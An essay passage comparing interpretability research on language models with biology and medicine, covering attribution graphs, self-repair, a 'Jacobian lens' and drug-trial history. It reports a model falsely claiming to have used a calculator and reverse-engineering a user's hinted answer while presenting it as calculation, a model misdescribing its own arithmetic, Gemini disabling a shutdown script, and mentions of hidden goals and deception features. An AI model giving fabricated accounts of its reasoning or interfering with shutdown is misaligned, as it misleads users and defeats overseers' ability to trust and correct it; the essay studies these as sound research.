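Lindsey and colleagues combined several of these methods to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorized the answer from similar sentences in training. The output would be "Austin" in both cases.

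They first built an attribution graph, using a technique that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues had developed in *Circuit Tracing* on a smaller model with 18 layers. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. The researchers built a substitute for the model that replaced the neurons in the MLP layers with 30 million features, produced by a type of transcoder. They kept the model's attention patterns for this prompt and, wherever the substitute's activations differed from the model's, added a correction that they could not interpret. Then they calculated how strongly the features influenced one another, discarded the weak influences and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

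The main paths in the resulting graph were:

- Dallas → Texas → say "Austin"
- capital → say a capital → say "Austin"
- Dallas → say "Austin"

The first two paths together make up the two-step reasoning, and the third is a shortcut that bypasses Texas. The model therefore seemed to use both suspected methods at once. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths like these for almost every prompt they examined.

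The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it on the real model. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features and those for saying "Austin" weakened, but the features for saying a capital hardly changed. The model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "capital" features instead, the features for saying a capital weakened and the "Texas" features hardly changed. Neuropsychologists look for the same pattern in patients. If one injury harms speech but not comprehension, and another does the reverse, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the brain. The researchers also inhibited the features for saying a capital directly, and the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

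In the last test, which resembled a transplant, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a run of the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the shortcut was evidently too weak to keep "Austin" as the answer. The experiment does not show how much the shortcut contributes when nobody interferes. The researchers also tried other places, and those that were not U.S. states required a stronger intervention to change the answer. They suggest that such places fit less naturally into the circuit.

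Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments was guaranteed. The procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes. They also named and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

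### Compensation

One reason why removing a part can have less effect than expected is that another part compensates for it. A well-known example in genetics is MyoD, a gene that can turn other kinds of cell into muscle. In 1992 Michael Rudnicki, Rudolf Jaenisch and colleagues reported that mice without MyoD had apparently normal muscles, and that the activity of a related gene, Myf5, had risen. A year later they reported that mice lacking both genes formed no skeletal muscle. From the first experiment alone, someone might have concluded that MyoD did nothing for muscle.

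Language models show something similar. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by its effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before converting scores into probabilities. A layer's direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the preferred answer's logit. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers remove the layer and let the rest of the network respond.

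McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also harm the layers that depend on it. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

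Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in several families of models, on ordinary text and with much smaller removals. They ablated single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word. If researchers remove the head and the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

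Part of self-repair comes from rescaling. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually makes that size smaller, so the remaining activations are scaled up. For example, if the correct word has a score of 15 and rescaling enlarges everything by 2%, the word gains 0.3, which offsets most of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair, and they think self-repair as a whole is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

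Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. In their view, the parts that seem to help, which they call counterweights, were already working against the removed signal and have less to oppose once it is gone, so no backup is turning on. Lindsey and colleagues had noticed something like this in the Dallas example, where a late feature made "Austin" less likely just when it was about to be the next word. They suspected that such features regulate the model's confidence.

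Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal from these neurons gradually, on a scale they call the dose, written λ. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. A backup that switches on would stay the same until the signal fell below some level. A counterweight should change steadily, along a straight line:

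contribution to the verdict = baseline + γ × λ

The slope γ is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two further doses, with a typical error of about 9% of a part's range.

The dose scale also shows why a simple deletion can mislead. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The halfway point is 4, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2. A researcher trying to delete the signal would instead push the model further toward "false" than the false statement does.

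This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but the experiments covered a narrow set of tasks. The researchers chose parts that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the straight line holds only within the normal range of activations. They also tested GPT-2 Small on a different task, where seven of the ten attention heads they could examine followed the rule. Nobody has yet shown that this rule explains the irregular self-repair that Rushing and Nanda saw in ordinary text.

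Compensation also has different origins in organisms and networks. Mutations disable genes, so evolution may favor animals that can cope with the loss, but a language model never loses a layer in normal use. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and might have trained it to compensate for missing parts. They speculate that training itself sometimes disrupts components, which would favor networks that can work without them.

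In both fields, a deletion that changes little is weak evidence that the deleted part does nothing. Geneticists therefore remove two genes at once, and interpretability researchers can ablate several components together. Varying the strength of a signal also gives information that a single deletion cannot.

### Cells and features

The comparison is weakest at the basic unit of study. A cell has a membrane and can divide. Two biologists looking at the same stained tissue will largely agree on the boundaries between cells. Larger parts often have clear edges too. *Neural networks and the human body*, an informal blog post, points out that membranes separate the organs, whereas researchers have no such obvious guide to the scale at which to study a neural network.

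Features have no such clear definition, as Lindsey and colleagues concede, and Sharkey and colleagues say that nobody has found a satisfactory formal one. The features researchers find depend on their tools. A larger autoencoder may replace one feature for cats with separate features for Siamese and Persian cats. Features also commonly miss cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for words beginning with "e" may stay inactive on "elephant" because the feature for elephants covers that word. Even a feature with a sensible label can respond to several aspects of its subject. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to Texan law and government, which have little to do with finding the state's capital.

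Olah's comparisons reflect the same uncertainty. He likens features to veins, species and genes, and genes may be the best match. Biologists did decades of useful genetics before they knew what genes were made of, and the boundaries of a gene are still sometimes set by convention. Sharkey and colleagues likewise think confused concepts can be useful in practice.

An unclear unit therefore does little harm to an experiment like the Texas swap, which needed only a group of features whose manipulation changed the answer as predicted. But an unclear unit is a serious problem for any plan that depends on counting features or listing them all. If a larger autoencoder splits one feature into five, researchers have no agreed way to decide when the list is complete.

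### The case for the life sciences' strategies

The methods in each of these pairs differ in some way, but the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that biology can still guide AI research. They argue that researchers should study a sufficiently complex AI system as they would an organism. Their analogy is between research strategies, so it doesn't require each method to have an exact counterpart.

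Kästner and Crook criticize the usual approach in the wider field of explainable AI, which they call divide and conquer. Researchers who take this approach develop separate tools for separate questions. One tool, LIME, estimates which parts of an input mattered most for a particular decision. Others identify what would have had to be different for, say, a loan application to succeed. Kästner and Crook consider such tools useful, but think that no collection of their results explains how the system works. Without such an explanation, people cannot anticipate what the system will do in new situations.

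One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool like LIME could show that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers who studied the model's neurons found some that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Testers could have found the mistake with a pen and paper, but only if they had thought to try it.

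Kästner and Crook recommend a set of activities that biologists use together: breaking a behavior down into simpler functions, finding the parts that perform them, manipulating those parts, and trying to rebuild the mechanism. Their main example is the work of Olah and his colleagues on curve detection in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers first generated images that activated each neuron strongly, and grouped the neurons by what they seemed to detect. They then traced the connections of the curve detectors back to the input. In this circuit of about 50,000 parameters, they found that early layers detect short lines, which later layers combine into curves. To check that the curve detectors were not simply responding to particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colors and fills. Finally, one of the researchers set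 the weights of a new network by hand, following the same design, and it responded to curves in much the same way.

Rebuilding the circuit is the most impressive step, and biologists can seldom do anything like it. If someone can build a working copy from an explanation, the explanation probably leaves out little that matters. But the example covers only the first five layers of an image network. Kästner and Crook say that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole, and the curve circuit explains far less than that.

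Kästner and Crook respond to the objection that large models have too many parameters by arguing that patterns recur and that researchers often don't need to describe every parameter. This is reasonable, but it weakens the promise of understanding the whole system. Another objection is that biologists don't fully understand living things either. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful about AI, partly because researchers have complete access to a network.

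Critics also say the work is too slow to keep up with new models. Kästner and Crook expect findings about one model to help with the next, since many systems have similar designs. Experiments by Ahmad and colleagues give this some support. All four of their models had one or two central neurons and a set of counterweights, though the neurons were in different layers, so researchers had to locate them again in each model. Kästner and Crook add that slowness could be an advantage, because governments and the public would have more time to respond if developers had to explain a system's mechanisms before using it where mistakes have serious consequences.

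## What can case studies of a model's internals establish?

Much interpretability research proceeds as a naturalist does with an unfamiliar animal, describing it first and explaining it later. Researchers pick a behavior, look inside the model with as few assumptions as they can, describe the mechanism they find, test the description by intervening on the model, and add the case to a collection. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researchers to naturalists studying a complex system. They find it strange that people have to observe a neural network and experiment on it to learn how it works, even though it is a mathematical object whose every number is available.

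Lindsey and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that guessing the right mechanism is often the hardest step. Someone who suspects a mechanism can test for it with a simple tool such as a probe. But training can produce mechanisms that nobody would think to test for, and Lindsey and colleagues expect this to happen more often as models become more capable. They add that many conceptual breakthroughs in biology built on earlier descriptive science.

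The study of cell division is a good example. Around 1880 Walter Flemming stained dividing salamander cells and described, stage by stage, how threads form in the nucleus and are then shared between the two new cells. He did not know what these threads, later named chromosomes, were for. About twenty years later, after biologists had rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance, Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri saw that chromosomes behave as Mendel's hereditary factors should, and proposed that chromosomes carry them. Their theory depended on the earlier descriptions and on biologists having by then seen the same process in many plants and animals, since a drawing of one salamander cell would have supported very little.

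### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Language models write one word or word fragment at a time, so the model could have improvised most of the line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, as the researchers expected. It could also have chosen the rhyme in advance and written toward it.

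Important parts of the attribution graph for the word "rabbit" lay at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for rhymes, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green" from another poem. They tried this at one position in the text at a time, and it affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. The plan also influenced how the model built the sentence. At the word "like" in the middle of the line, the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose words that suited a line ending in "habit".

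Lindsey and colleagues then injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into the model on 25 randomly sampled poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." One of the lines they list as a success ends in "hare", so it is unclear how strictly they counted.

This 70% measures how reliably the model follows an inserted plan, not how often it makes a plan itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model hadn't planned or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

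### Working backwards from a hint

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may assume that the written steps are the ones the model actually used. Lindsey and colleagues checked this on three math problems. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did compute the square root of 64, as it had written. In another, it had to find cos(23423), which it cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

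In the third problem, the model again needed cos(23423), which it then had to multiply by 5. This time the user mentioned having worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this, and so arrived at the user's answer. According to the graph, it had obtained the 0.8 by working backwards:

4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

The cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. The model's figure was close enough that a reader could have taken it for a rough calculation.

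When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. They also changed the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested, but in the square root problem it kept reaching the correct answer, though with some second-guessing. Changing the suggested answer is an especially useful test because it checks a claim about the model's internals using only its outputs.

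The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. The example is somewhat artificial, and they had a clear idea of what they might find. The graph doesn't show why the model used the hint at all, because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given. Failing to find something is also weaker evidence than finding it. In the calculator example, the researchers saw no calculation behind the model's guess, but they could not rule out one that their method had missed.

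### Model biology

Nanda, of Google DeepMind, uses the term "model biology" for research that applies this approach to worrying behavior. He told Wiblin in his 80,000 Hours interview that real examples of the dangers safety researchers predicted are starting to appear, and that he wants model biology to establish whether people should be concerned. One example of this research is his team's investigation of Gemini, which had disabled a shutdown script out of confusion.

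Nanda also warned that researchers in the field can easily fool themselves. Many explanations may fit the same observations, and it is tempting to become attached to one. He gave his own paper "A Toy Model of Universality" as an example. He began it with a hypothesis and found what seemed to be good evidence for it, but later research showed that the hypothesis was only partly right.

Another of his examples is an experiment by David Bau's group, which edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced one stored fact with another. But later work showed that if a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer "Rome". Nanda compared the model's memory to a database in which the edit had apparently left the old record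 in place and added a new one strong enough to outweigh it. The directions to Rome were consistent with either replacing the old fact or adding a stronger one.

The same problem could affect the rhyme experiments, because a strong injection of "green" might overwhelm the model's usual way of writing a line. The better evidence for planning is that the "rabbit" features were active at the line break before anyone intervened, and that suppressing them changed the line.

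Nanda's remedy is to judge methods by how well they work on practical tasks. If a team with a new technique can find a model's hidden goal faster than teams without it, he is satisfied that the technique captures something real, even if the team has missed some nuance. This is a good test of a technique, but it doesn't verify a particular explanation. The Eiffel Tower edit made the model say "Rome", but the obvious account of why it worked was wrong.

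### A workspace of unspoken words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) drew on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialized processes that mostly run without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether language models have developed something with a similar function. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

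Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a model is disposed to say at some point, even if it never says them. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the activations in the final layer, at the current word and at all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ small change in this layer's activations)

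J is a table of numbers. If raising one activation by 0.1 raises a final activation by 0.2 on average, the entry for that pair is 2. To read a layer, the researchers multiply its activations by J and then apply the weights the model normally uses to score possible next words, which gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one context and leaves the model's general tendency to put a concept into words.

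Only about 25 of these words are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that such a small set of words can describe. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers asked it to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model named it. When they swapped the patterns for soccer and rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They also asked the model to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. The model copied the sentence, and "orange" appeared at the top of the lens. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. A concept appeared less often when they told a model to ignore it than when they told the model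 to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. People have the same difficulty when told not to think of a white bear.

The researchers also split the activation pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for 6–7% of the pattern's variance, and a part outside it. They then used each part, at equal strength, to try to change which item the model reported thinking of. The part inside the J-space brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside.

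A gap in this direction is unsurprising, because the lens selects patterns for their effect on words, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link with verbal report follows from how they built the lens. Their results on properties they did not build in are more informative. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do without writing anything down.

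The lens also misses information that the model uses. When the researchers had the model predict the next word of a passage about past events, it produced a word in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they used the same passage but asked the model when the events took place. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable.

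Gurnee and colleagues point out that the comparison with the brain is incomplete. The brain's workspace sends information back to the specialized processes through loops, whereas the broadcasting they observed happens in a single pass through the layers. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's leading proponents, discussed the work with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that the report was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions. Questions from outside experts are a useful check, but experiments added in reply are not the same as tests that researchers fixed in advance.

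This study supports broader claims than the rhyme study because it covered many concepts in several kinds of task, and its key results also held in two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But Anthropic developed all three models, so the results may partly reflect how it trains them.

### Which cases enter the collection

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case studies they published are successes, and they call them "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even these explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

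Suppose researchers try 100 prompts, get clear graphs for 25 and find a certain mechanism in 20 of those. The mechanism might operate in as few as 20 of the 100 prompts or as many as 95, because the graphs for the other 75 were unclear. To conclude that it operates in about 80% of the prompts, the researchers would have to assume that those 75 resemble the 25 with clear graphs.

That assumption is doubtful because the method fails on particular kinds of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature that responds to text following "(B)". It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was the right year, because that step depended on attention. In another case, someone asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled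 words was uninterpretable error, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse. Researchers who use the method will therefore see some kinds of mechanism far more often than others. The failure on the scrambled request is worrying because people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write unusual prompts.

Even a clear graph describes only the replacement that researchers built for the model. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, a measure of how far its reconstructions differed from the real outputs of the MLP layers. The best error for a smaller, 18-layer model was about 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model's replacement without corrections, its most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it left out words that the original model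 predicted easily.

Once corrected for a given prompt, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but the two could still work differently inside. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore better evidence for one step between nearby features than for a long chain of steps, unless someone has tested the chain in the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the capital of Texas.

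Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behaviorally faithful explanations, which give the same outputs as the model, from explanatorily faithful ones, which also match the steps inside it. For example, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one set of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and the model then combined the two to get 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method always gives the right sum, but it doesn't match the steps the model used.

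### What an existence proof supports

Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least one context. A single case can refute a general claim. Anyone who claims that language models never prepare for words further ahead has to explain the "rabbit" features. Likewise, the cosine problem refutes the claim that a model's written reasoning always shows how it reached its answer.

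One platypus egg is enough to show that some mammals lay eggs, but a zoologist has to survey many species to learn that hardly any others do. Similarly, the rhyme study doesn't show how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans, whether it makes longer or more complex plans, or whether other models plan. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a list of candidate words is a very simple plan, and that they don't know how a model would represent a more complicated one.

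For some purposes, it is enough to show that something happens once. If an investigator finds that a model is pursuing a harmful aim in one conversation, its developer has reason to act before anyone knows how common this is. But a handful of successful cases is far from enough to show that a model is usually honest or that its written reasoning is generally reliable.

### Sampling, preregistration and prediction

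To estimate how common a mechanism is, researchers could draw prompts at random from a defined group and report every result, including the graphs they could not read. The margin of error on such an estimate is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of prompts in which they find the mechanism and n is the number of prompts. If they found planned words in 50 of 100 randomly chosen poems, the margin would be about 10 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 40% and 60%. This would still be the share of poems in which the tool can detect a plan. The share in which the model plans could be higher, and a larger sample would not remove that uncertainty.

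Preregistration means writing down the hypothesis, the planned analysis and what would count as failure before looking at the results. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. That is reasonable during exploration, but it makes effects look stronger than they would at a layer chosen beforehand. Researchers can preregister follow-up experiments even though they can't preregister a first look at something unknown. Lindsey and colleagues neither preregistered a follow-up nor ran a blinded comparison. They believe they found mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they describe this belief as subjective. In the rhyme study, at least, the result contradicted their expectation, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation.

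Blinding would help with the labels on features. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labeled addition features from example texts alone. They thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could find this mistake by checking all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every case for a feature about harmful requests, so a wrong label there would be much harder to notice.

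The most demanding test of an explanation is a held-out prediction, one about cases that played no part in forming the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues found the same "6 + 9" feature active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as their account of addition predicts. In another case, a graph suggested that the model was most likely to break off a harmful answer at the start of a new sentence, so the researchers asked it not to use punctuation. It then became somewhat more likely to continue.

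Gurnee and colleagues made a riskier prediction. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to answer questions differently should also change how it behaves when nobody questions it. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved in conversations without interruptions, although they had not trained that behavior directly. When they removed the concepts that this training had added to the J-space, most of the improvement disappeared.

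Other researchers must also be able to repeat such tests. Naturalists keep specimens in museums so others can check their descriptions. Anyone can explore the published graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outsiders can't run new interventions on it because its weights are not public. The Jacobian lens is easier to check because its readings for several open models are available on the website Neuronpedia.

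## What has medicine achieved with partial understanding, and where did it fail?

The reply from biology depends on the historical claim that doctors have prevented and treated many diseases without fully understanding the body. This is true, but doctors have also harmed patients with treatments whose effects they thought they understood. Those harms matter to the analogy as much as the cures do. Interpretability researchers hope to find ways of changing a model's behavior and to show that a model is safe, and medicine uses different methods for these two tasks.

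### Unexplained genes in the simplest cell

JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built in 2016, shows how incomplete biological knowledge remains. It has the smallest genome of any known bacterium that can live on its own in a laboratory medium. The researchers started with a synthetic genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a parasite of goats, which had 901 genes. They inserted pieces of DNA into the genes to find out which ones the cell needed, then built a new genome almost entirely from those. The new genome has 473 genes, 438 of which code for proteins, and the cell takes about three hours to divide, compared with one hour for the original.

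The researchers knew this genome's full sequence but could not explain what much of it did. According to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019), 149 of the genes (about 31%) had no specific known function when the cell was first reported. Researchers could not assign 79 of these to even a broad functional category.

Biologists have since reduced the number of unexplained genes. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, looked for missing functions as an engineer would, and they and others have proposed functions for several dozen genes. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, examined 56 proteins that were still unexplained after the 2016 proposals. They compared the proteins with databases of known ones, partly using shapes predicted by the AI system AlphaFold,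 and found informative similarities for 16. Nobody has tested these predictions experimentally.

Some of the predictions are puzzling. Several of the proteins resemble toxins and antitoxins that other bacteria use against viruses, although this cell lives in a medium without viruses. Some also lack the parts they would need to work as enzymes. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that inserting DNA into one gene may have disturbed its neighbors, so that a few genes looked essential only because of their position, but they think this cannot explain every case.

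Despite these gaps, researchers knew enough to build a mathematical model of the cell's metabolism, because more than 240 of its proteins closely resemble well-studied ones. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes and trillions of cells, so doctors work with far larger gaps in knowledge.

### Three successes

In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner took matter from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and scratched it into the arm of an eight-year-old boy. Some weeks later he exposed the boy to smallpox, and he did not fall ill. Jenner knew that people who had caught cowpox, a mild disease, seemed to escape smallpox. He did not know that germs cause disease, which scientists established decades after his death, and nobody had yet discovered viruses or antibodies. He believed the protection lasted for life, but doctors learned from later outbreaks that it fades and that people need to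 be vaccinated again. Even so, vaccination eventually ended smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980.

Jenner's smallpox vaccine supports interpretability less than it seems to. Jenner had observed a pattern and tested it on a person, but he knew almost nothing about the mechanism. The closest counterpart in AI would be a safety measure that developers adopt because it works in tests, so a skeptic who trusts only behavioral tests could cite Jenner too.

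Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukemia, is much closer to what interpretability researchers hope for. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an unusually small chromosome in the cancer cells of patients with this disease. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces, and biologists later found that the exchange fuses two genes into one, BCR-ABL. The fused gene produces an enzyme that is always active and makes white blood cells multiply. In 1990 researchers put the gene into the bone marrow of mice, and the mice developed a similar leukemia. Chemists at Ciba-Geigy then made imatinib, which blocks the enzyme. Brian Druker and colleagues reported in 2001 that blood counts had returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day.

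Researchers understood one faulty enzyme and how to block it, but not why the chromosomes exchange pieces or which patients would relapse. Some cancers became resistant to imatinib, often because a mutation changed the enzyme so that the drug no longer fitted. In 2006 a research group described ten patients who had developed heart failure on imatinib, and suggested that healthy heart cells need ABL, the normal version of the enzyme. A review of 1,276 patients then found symptoms of heart failure in 22, or 1.7%. The laboratory work gave doctors a reason to look for heart failure, but they needed patients' records to find out how common it was.

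Checkpoint immunotherapy, a newer cancer treatment, began with research on how the body controls T cells, the immune cells that attack infected cells and tumors. A receptor called CD28 helps activate them, and another, CTLA-4, restrains them. In 1995 biologists reported that mice bred without CTLA-4 died within weeks, as their T cells multiplied and invaded their organs. A year later James Allison's laboratory gave normal mice an antibody that blocks CTLA-4, and the mice rejected tumors. In a later trial of 676 patients with advanced melanoma, those who received ipilimumab, an antibody that blocks human CTLA-4, lived a median of about 10 months, compared with 6.4 months for those who received only an experimental vaccine.

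Researchers also had reason to expect, from the mice without CTLA-4, that the treatment would make the immune system attack healthy organs, and it did. Between 10% and 15% of the patients on ipilimumab had severe immune reactions, and the trial's investigators attributed 14 deaths to the study drugs. Nobody could have calculated these figures from the mice, and doctors still can't reliably tell which patients will benefit.

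### Harms that nobody foresaw

The antibody TGN1412, from the German company TeGenero, acted on the same control system by stimulating CD28. In animals, it mainly activated regulatory T cells, which hold other immune cells back, so its developers had a plausible reason to expect that it could treat diseases in which the immune system attacks the body. Monkeys had tolerated 500 times the dose chosen for people, and the outer part of CD28, where the antibody binds, is identical in those monkeys and in humans.

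On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in London received 0.1 milligrams of the antibody TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight, and two others received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by doctors who treated the men in intensive care, reports that all six who received the drug had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. In the first hour, their median blood level of TNF-α, a protein that promotes inflammation, rose from 2.8 to about 1,760 picograms per milliliter. Within 16 hours, all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, but some suffered permanent injury, according to *Living in LALA land?*, a later review of antibody design.

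The trial's schedule made the accident worse. The infusions were ten minutes apart, and the first severe headaches came 50 minutes or more after a dose, so most of the men had received the drug before anyone could have noticed a problem. CORDIS's *experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a group of experts appointed by the British government recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to one person and then waiting, a precaution that requires no knowledge of CD28.

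Explaining the reaction took years. In the first laboratory tests on blood after the trial, TGN1412 did not trigger a release of inflammatory proteins, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* (2007) describes how researchers reproduced the reaction in human white blood cells by first fixing the antibody in place. Another part of the explanation was that effector memory cells, a class of T cells, have the CD28 receptor in people but lack it in these monkeys, which nobody knew in 2006, as *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* notes. The antibody strongly activated those cells in people. The monkeys had still released small amounts of inflammatory proteins, and *TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster* argues that this should have made the developers more cautious.

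The developers' theory was partly right. When researchers later resumed trials of the antibody under another name, they started at a thousandth of the 2006 dose. At low doses, it activated regulatory T cells without setting off the dangerous reaction. The theory had accounted for this activation but not for the reaction, which was the effect that mattered most at the dose the men received.

Heart medicine provides a larger example of a reasonable theory that misled doctors. Heart attack survivors who have many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo in patients whose extra beats had already decreased on the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died,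 compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo (8.3% against 3.5%). The drugs had suppressed the beats as intended but more than doubled the death rate. A researcher who weakens a feature linked to deception and then sees fewer lies on a test has evidence much like what those doctors had before the trial.

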